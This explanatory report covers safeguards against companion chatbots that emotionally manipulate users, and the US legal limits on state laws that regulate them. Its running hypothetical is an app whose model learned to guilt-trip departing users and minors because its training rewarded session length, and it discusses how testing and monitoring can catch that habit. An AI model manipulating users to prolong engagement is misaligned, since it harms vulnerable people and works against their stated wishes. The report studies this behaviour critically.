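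OpenAI has published more than most developers about how well its safeguards work. In *Helping people when they need it most*, it admitted that they can become less reliable as a conversation grows. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long suicide and self-harm conversations had improved by 50%, partly because ChatGPT had learned to connect a later request with earlier signs of distress. A rate of 95% can't rise by half, so the two figures must come from different tests, and the second is hard to interpret without the starting rate.

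The best evidence from real users comes from Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 of its conversations. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations involving suicide or self-harm that Ash's separate safety classifier had missed. The chatbot itself had still given crisis resources in 77 of them, which is a good reason to use both safeguards. Several of the researchers work for Ash's developer, and a product designed for therapy probably handles these conversations better than an ordinary companion app would.

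These studies measured what a chatbot wrote, so none shows how many people called the number they were given or whether calling helped.

### What a 95% detector means for an operator

Suppose the invented app handles a million messages a day, and one in 1,000 of them is risky. Its detector catches 95% of risky messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it therefore catches 950 risky messages, misses 50, and raises 9,990 false alarms (1% of the 999,000 harmless messages). Only 950 of its 10,940 alerts, or about 9%, are for risky messages.

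The detector can still be useful, but its false alarms limit what the operator can sensibly do with an alert. It is reasonable to show a hotline number to ten people who don't need it in order to reach one who does, but not to call the police on all of them. If human reviewers spent two minutes on each alert, the firm would need about 46 of them working eight-hour shifts every day.

The firm could add a second check that keeps 95% of the real alerts and only 5% of the false ones. That would leave about 1,400 alerts, 64% of them real, but missed messages would rise from 50 to about 98. The firm could use the first detector to show the hotline number and the second to decide which conversations a person should read.

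The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common risky messages are. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. At that rate, only 4.5% of the same detector's alerts would be real. In a random sample of 600 Ash conversations, six (1%) involved suicide or self-harm. Stamatis and colleagues' auditing model flagged 11 conversations, including all six, so 54.5% of its alerts were real. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

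Heavy users get more false alarms. If each harmless message independently has a 1% chance of triggering a hotline notice, someone who sends 100 harmless messages in an evening has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. After a few weeks she may stop reading the notices. People in crisis also send several messages, which gives the classifier more chances to detect the risk, but it may miss every message for the same reason. One Ash user referred to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colours, which the classifier didn't recognise.

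In the annual reports that California will require, an operator that used this detector and showed a referral after every alert would report almost 4 million referrals a year, most of them to people who weren't at risk. A high count might therefore mean that an app has many suicidal users, or just that its detector is oversensitive.

### Age checks, parental controls and limits on access

Stricter rules for minors only work if the operator can tell which users are minors. Asking for a date of birth costs the operator little, but users can easily lie. Other methods include checking an identity document, estimating age from a face, or guessing it from how someone writes. The American standards institute NIST tested six face-based estimators in 2024, and the most accurate was off by an average of 3.1 years on a set of visa photographs. An error of that size is enough for a 16-year-old to be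 classed as an adult.

Suppose the invented app has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 minors, and its age check misclassifies 10% of each group. It would treat 10,000 minors as adults and 90,000 adults as minors, so half of the people under the children's rules would be adults. A stricter setting would catch more of the missed minors but restrict more adults. Misclassified adults could prove their age with a document, but this would give their legal identity to a firm that stores their private conversations.

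A firm can rely less on age checks by making the safer behaviour the default for everyone. If its chatbot doesn't guilt-trip anyone, the firm doesn't need to know users' ages to protect children from guilt trips. Age checks matter more for features that adults legitimately want and children shouldn't have, such as sexual role-play.

Parental controls have a different weakness because they depend on a parent knowing about the account. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes OpenAI's plans to strengthen protections for teenagers and let users add trusted contacts. A parent's time limit can end a session whatever the companion says. But a record of hours used won't show that the companion begged the child to stay, and a parent who reads the chats may cause the child to switch to an account the parent doesn't know about.

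Banning minors from companion chatbots would spare those who stay off them the guilt trips, but whether it makes them safer overall depends on what they turn to instead. Based on Liao and colleagues' figures, a suicidal teenager who moved from Character.AI to Claude would probably get better replies, while one who moved to Grok might not. To measure a ban's effect, researchers would have to follow the teenagers who lost access, not just count closed accounts.

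### Changing what training rewards

The safeguards so far mostly do not change the model's habits. The most direct remedy for the invented app would be to stop rewarding session length, because the model would then get no reward for prolonging sessions with guilt trips. But the habit could persist if it came from the reward for user ratings or from human writing, so the firm would have to retest the goodbyes before saying the change had worked.

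Developers can also train a model to discourage emotional reliance. In October 2025, OpenAI described training ChatGPT to encourage real-world relationships when users seemed too attached to it. The company estimated that this cut replies that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance by about 80% in real use. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the share of replies that met the standards rose from 50% to 97%. However, OpenAI wrote the standards itself and measured the model's replies, not whether users became less dependent. The clinicians who rated replies in its wider review agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

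A third approach is to adjust how strongly the model seeks a relationship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that varied this trait. Relationship-seeking models made people more attached, but attachment was strongest at a moderate setting. A firm that lowered the trait from an extreme setting could therefore make its users more attached, so it would need to measure attachment at several settings.

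### Testing, monitoring and withdrawing an update

Before release, the firm could write a set of scripted goodbyes based on the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested. If 1% of the model's replies were manipulative, the firm would need 299 goodbyes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95). It should run that many for each kind of user it is worried about, such as minors and people who sound lonely, because a model can treat these groups differently. This would take a few hours of computing and some review. OpenAI has added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model.

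For crisis replies, the firm could start with VERA-MH, an open test of how chatbots handle suicidal users. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) reports agreement of 0.81 between the test's automated judge and clinicians, slightly higher than the 0.77 among the clinicians themselves.

Tests before release can miss behaviour that appears only with real users, so the firm also needs to monitor the app. Manipulative replies to goodbyes are much easier to monitor than responses to suicidal crises because users say goodbye all the time. Suppose the firm reviews 1,000 random goodbyes a week and usually finds about ten manipulative replies. Chance alone would rarely raise that number above about 17. If an update tripled the rate, the reviewers would find about 30 and could report the problem within a week. Because they would be reading private conversations, the firm should remove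 names and tell users about the reviews.

Withdrawing an update is the last resort, and each day of delay exposes users to more manipulation. If users say goodbye 200,000 times a day and an update raises the share of manipulative replies from 1% to 30%, it adds 58,000 manipulative replies a day. Releasing the update to 1% of users first would cut that to 580. But a small trial protects users only if it measures the behaviour that might go wrong, and OpenAI's trial of its April 2025 update did not.

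The hypothetical firm may have no earlier version to restore, because its app has guilt-tripped users since its first release. The closest substitute is the A/B test version with plain goodbyes, which the firm could give to all users while it retrains the model.

### The file a provider would need

If a regulator challenged the app, the firm would want to show that any remaining manipulation was incidental and that it had taken appropriate measures, as the European Commission's exception requires. Much the same evidence would support a defence of "reasonable measures" in Washington or Oregon. For this app, the file should contain:

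| Record | What it should show |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | That the firm considered, before training, how rewarding session length and ratings could produce guilt trips, and what it decided |
| Training changes | The rate of manipulative goodbyes before and after each change, including any new tactic that replaced an old one |
| Release tests | The scripts, the definition of a manipulative reply, separate results for minors and lonely users, and the name of whoever approved the release |
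| Crisis protocol | Detection and false-alarm rates, results from long conversations, and checks that referrals suit the user's country |
| Notices and breaks | What users saw and when, and whether the firm tested the wording for distress |
| Age checks | Error rates for users just under and just over 18, and how a wrongly restricted adult can appeal |
| Monitoring | Weekly samples of goodbyes, dated complaints, and the rate at which the firm would withdraw an update |
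| Incidents | Each warning, who read it, what the firm did and how long it took |

A firm's file would be strong evidence if it showed that the firm had cut manipulative goodbyes from 30% to 1% and had checked that users no longer spent extra time in the chat after them. Policies without measured rates would not be strong evidence, however many the file contained. The firm should also keep the results of failed fixes, since they help explain why it chose its measures.

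In version A, the firm can start keeping these records now. This may reduce a fine and will help protect future users, but new tests won't show that the firm took care before the release. In version B, the firm would have to explain why the first two entries under incidents were the tester's warning and the release of the app.

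## Free speech and federal limits on state chatbot laws

In the United States, a firm with weak documentation could still win by challenging the state law itself. It could argue that the law violates the First Amendment, which bars governments from restricting free speech, that the law is too vague to follow, or that federal law overrides it. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on such a challenge to a companion chatbot law. The best guides to how courts might rule are injury lawsuits and the long-running litigation over state social media laws.

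### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

The fullest ruling so far came in *Garcia*, the case about Sewell Setzer's death. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because its users have a right to receive its chatbots' output. According to AEI's *free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors*, the company relied on a long line of cases dismissing negligence and product claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech blamed for a minor's suicide.

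In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) accepted part of this argument. Judge Conway let the company assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor challenge a law on behalf of the young men it couldn't serve. But the company also had to show that the chatbots' output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that at this early stage. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects because they communicate ideas, but Conway thought it had not explained how its chatbots resembled games in this respect.

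Conway also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barrett reasoned that an algorithm carries out a human choice about what to express if a platform writes it to remove posts that support some position. She wondered whether any human has made such a choice if the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model decides what that means. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second case.

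Conway only declined to decide whether the chatbot's output is protected speech, and the settlement means she never will in that case. Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, overstates the ruling by describing it as deciding that the output isn't protected because it lacks human intention. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* noted in July 2026 that courts had given no definitive guidance. In October, a widow was arguing in federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense in her suit over the Florida State University shooting, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

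Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls Conway's doubt plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. He thinks the only question a court could reasonably ask is who the speaker is. The free-speech group FIRE similarly argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the order ignores how expressive language models are. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government, in *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, that denying protection would allow restrictions based on viewpoint. A state could, for instance, forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also prefers protecting AI output to letting governments decide what it may contain.

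On the other side, Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who represents families suing social media companies, told Bloomberg Government that chatbot output isn't meant to communicate anyone's thoughts. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in *Garcia* that the output wasn't protected speech and that the court should at least wait for evidence.

Branum's worry seems a decisive objection to a rule that chatbot output is never protected speech. People read that output for ideas and information, and it would be strange if a state could censor an answer about abortion because a model wrote it. But that leaves open whether a state may forbid a chatbot to beg a 15-year-old not to log off.

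### Whose speech it would be

The firm behind the invented app can answer an intent test by saying that nobody chose the guilt trips, but on Barrett's reasoning, that defence makes it harder to call them the firm's own expression. The firm has a slightly better free speech claim in version B than in version A, because in version B it knew about the guilt trips and could say that it kept a clingy personality on purpose. Saying so, however, would give a regulator the missing proof of intent.

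Relying on users' right to receive speech avoids this problem because that right doesn't depend on who wrote the words. Goldman points out that this argument also lets a company avoid admitting that it publishes them. He supports the defendants on most points but is uneasy about celebrating a listener's rights when the listener was allegedly addicted and harmed himself.

The argument applies especially poorly to goodbyes, because the user has just said she wants to stop. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop a company from sending them mail, and a state could compare its goodbye clause to that law. The comparison is imperfect because each householder chose which mail to refuse, whereas Washington's law applies even to teenagers who like it when a chatbot begs them to stay.

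### Regulating words or regulating a product

A state can also argue that it is regulating how a product works, much as Conway separated defects in Character.AI's design from the ideas its characters expressed. Goldman considers this distinction illusory, because nobody can describe a defect in such an app without describing what the app says to people. He also cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, reasoning that "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply because expression is impactful".

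Other judges have been more receptive to the states. In August 2026, a federal judge in California again refused to block a law that bars social media companies from showing children algorithmic feeds without parental consent. He told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting aren't protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The trade group NetChoice had argued that such laws interfere with companies' editorial judgment, a position EPIC opposed in court. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes a San Jose ruling from the same month for protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it.

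These rulings help some chatbot laws much more than others. A court can apply a rule about feeds without looking at what any post says, but to apply Washington's goodbye clause, it has to read the chatbot's reply and decide whether the reply simulates loneliness. This makes the clause easy to enforce, but it also makes the clause look like a restriction on content. A law that stopped companies from rewarding session length in training, or required a plain exit button, would be much easier to defend as regulation of design.

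### How the level of scrutiny decides the case

Once a court decides that a law restricts speech, it chooses how closely to examine the law, and that choice often settles the outcome. Under strict scrutiny, which usually applies when a law singles out speech for its content, the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail this test. Under intermediate scrutiny, the interest need only be important, and the law must not burden much more speech than necessary.

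*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) shows how hard it would be for a state law to survive strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies found only a correlation between the games and aggression. The evidence on companion chatbots has a similar gap, since nobody has published a randomised study of whether manipulative farewells cause lasting harm.

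Courts also consider how narrowly a law is tailored to its purpose. Suppose a companion chatbot sends minors 20,000 replies containing an emotional appeal, 1,000 of them after the user says goodbye. New York's ban on emotional appeals would cover all 20,000, including a character's sadness in a story about a lost dog. Washington's goodbye clause would cover at most 1,000, so it would have a better chance of surviving a free speech challenge.

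States have some ways to avoid strict scrutiny. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, and upheld it. A month earlier, Goldman had written that the First Amendment categorically ruled out compulsory age authentication. But the ruling concerned sexual material that states may keep from children, which doesn't include a chatbot's guilt trips. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, which would help a state act against an app that falsely promises to reveal a secret to get a user to renew a subscription. It is less clear that a false promise counts as commercial speech when it only keeps the user talking.

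Required notices usually face a more lenient test. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. The notice "You are talking to an AI" is plainly factual and doesn't restrict what the chatbot writes afterwards. Courts disagree about how far this test extends beyond advertising, but the case for such a notice is strong.

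A health warning is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. NetChoice (2026) is challenging a Minnesota law that requires social media companies to display warnings, arguing that it forces them to deliver the state's preferred message. A federal court blocked a similar Colorado requirement in 2025, and Colorado appealed. NetChoice also quotes *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a Supreme Court case about a counsellor's challenge to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. A chatbot operator could find that case useful because the counsellor's therapy consisted entirely of words, as do a companion chatbot's attempts to make users feel guilty.

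| State rule | Likely level of review | The state's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Lenient | Showing that the notice isn't too burdensome |
| Warning that companions may not suit some minors | Disputed | Showing that the warning is factual and uncontroversial |
| Limit on rewarding session length in training | Intermediate, or none if the court sees only product design | Connecting the reward to harm |
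| Ban on false promises used to sell subscriptions | Little or none | Showing that the promise is commercial and misleading |
| Ban on simulated loneliness at goodbyes | Probably strict, if the output is speech | Proving harm and the lack of a narrower remedy |

The notices are therefore the safest part of these laws in court, although the evidence that they help anyone is poor.

Industry groups have often succeeded in challenging broader rules in court. In 2025, Arkansas passed two laws to stop social media platforms from promoting addictive behaviour and to let parents sue over harmful content (Grajeda, 2025, *Internet group files another federal suit over Arkansas social media laws*). By December, the industry group NetChoice had won a preliminary injunction against one of them, Act 901. In a later suit against South Carolina, NetChoice listed six states where courts had paused similar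 laws, according to News From The States. A state that bans certain chatbot tactics should expect a quick legal challenge, although a preliminary injunction isn't a final ruling and companion chatbots differ from social media feeds.

### Whether an operator can tell what the law forbids

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they please. Courts demand more precision when a law affects speech, because people who are unsure what it prohibits will say less than the law allows.

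A law that banned "manipulative" chatbots without defining the term would be hard to defend in court, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The state laws are easier to defend because they list tactics, but the looser items, such as "excessive praise" in Washington's law and any flattery in New York's, could still be challenged.

The invented firm probably couldn't raise this vagueness objection against Washington's goodbye clause. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that someone whose conduct a law clearly covers can't challenge it as vague for others. The clause clearly covers a chatbot that tells a departing 15-year-old it will be lonely without her. A company whose chatbot only writes "Sleep well, I enjoyed this" would be a more sympathetic challenger.

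An intent requirement can save a vague law, because a company that was trying to keep children from leaving can hardly claim that it had no warning. But suppose reviewers find 300 manipulative replies among 1,000 goodbyes, and 40 of those replies came from a character description telling the companion to act jealous. A law requiring intent to manipulate would cover those 40 but not the 260 that the model learned to write in training. In version A, where nobody wrote such an instruction, it would cover none.

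In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court found that a village ordinance regulating items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs was clear enough. It read "designed" as referring to an item's objective features, not to what the shopkeeper or customer had in mind. If courts read Washington's "designed to" clauses the same way, an expert could use a chatbot's training rewards and test results to show that its replies work to discourage breaks. But the maker of a drug pipe chooses its shape, so the operator would answer that a habit the chatbot learned isn't designed even in this sense.

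A legislature could also require knowledge instead of purpose. An operator that kept a listed tactic after learning of it would be liable and couldn't plausibly claim that it lacked notice. This would cover version B, but it would still miss version A and would reward firms for not testing. A rule that precisely describes the reply and imposes a duty of reasonable care seems better. The description would give notice, and liability wouldn't depend on anyone's state of mind. But the rule would be weaker under the First Amendment, because the more exactly a statute describes the forbidden words, the more clearly it regulates content.

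### Why Section 230 may not help

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason people generally can't sue a social network over a stranger's post. It also overrides inconsistent state laws, so a company can use it to challenge a state statute as well as to defend against a lawsuit.

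A guilt-tripping message from a companion chatbot is different because no third party wrote it. The Act's protection covers only information from "another information content provider", and its definition of a provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. A company that trained the model, set its instructions and runs it seems at least partly responsible for what it writes. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, remarking that AI that generates text goes beyond picking or sorting other people's content.

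The company could reply that the model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt, but that argument is weak for a sentence that appears nowhere in the training data. Its argument is stronger when another user wrote the character, because a description such as "begs you never to leave" supplies part of the reply. Courts generally ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. In *Garcia*, the plaintiff alleged that even custom characters depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. If proved, that would count against the defence.

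A company that defends a chatbot's guilt trip as its own expression under the First Amendment also weakens its Section 230 defence, which covers only content provided by someone else. This may be another reason for companies to rely on their users' right to receive speech. Courts are letting some suits over AI-written statements go ahead. In July 2026, Google failed to end a defamation case over false statements its AI had made about the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

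### Federal attempts to override state laws

A valid federal law can override state law, which is called preemption, but a president can't do this by executive order alone. In a December 2025 order, President Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states' broadband funding. He also asked for a proposal to Congress that would override state AI laws except those on child safety. That exception applies only to the proposal, so it doesn't prevent the task force from suing over a law that protects children.

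The administration has since taken sides in at least one case about harmful AI products. In August 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). But the administration has mainly targeted other kinds of AI laws. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a July proposal that singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

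Congress could limit state laws far more. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The bill would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Washington's list would probably survive, since it governs what a finished product writes to children. A state law against rewarding models for longer sessions might not, because training is part of development. Such a bill could therefore most easily displace the kind of rule that is easiest to defend under the First Amendment.

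A Senate draft reported in September would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across both chambers. No bill overriding the state chatbot laws appears to have passed by early December 2026, so operators still have to comply with those laws.

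The best argument for a single national rule is the cost of complying with many different state rules. Ambrose (2026) warns in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that a patchwork of laws complicates compliance without protecting children, and recommends transparency, parental controls and narrowly targeted safeguards. Differences between states in age checks and notice intervals do make compliance harder. They matter less for rules on manipulation, since a firm that trains its model to say a plain goodbye meets the rules on goodbyes in Washington, Oregon and New York at once.

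### Federal companion chatbot bills

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is the strictest of the federal bills. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require operators to verify every user's age and make chatbots disclose that they aren't human. It would also criminally penalize companies that knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. Recklessness is easier to prove than purpose, but those offences wouldn't cover an ordinary guilt trip. The ban on access would protect children from guilt trips regardless of intent, but it would also keep them from harmless conversations and so provoke a much larger First Amendment fight.

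Two bipartisan bills from the summer of 2026 are less drastic. The SAFE KIDS Act, from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, is a general framework for child safety and privacy in chatbots, and Curtis named "unhealthy emotional dependence" among the concerns behind it (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or engage in romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

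The House passed a package of online child safety measures by a large margin on 29 June 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the Senate's versions of some measures differ. In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. No federal companion chatbot law appears to have resulted by early December. If one does, its effect will depend largely on whether it sets a minimum that states can exceed or a single standard that replaces theirs. A single standard limited to notices and parental controls would leave the invented app's guilt trips legal in states that are about to ban them.
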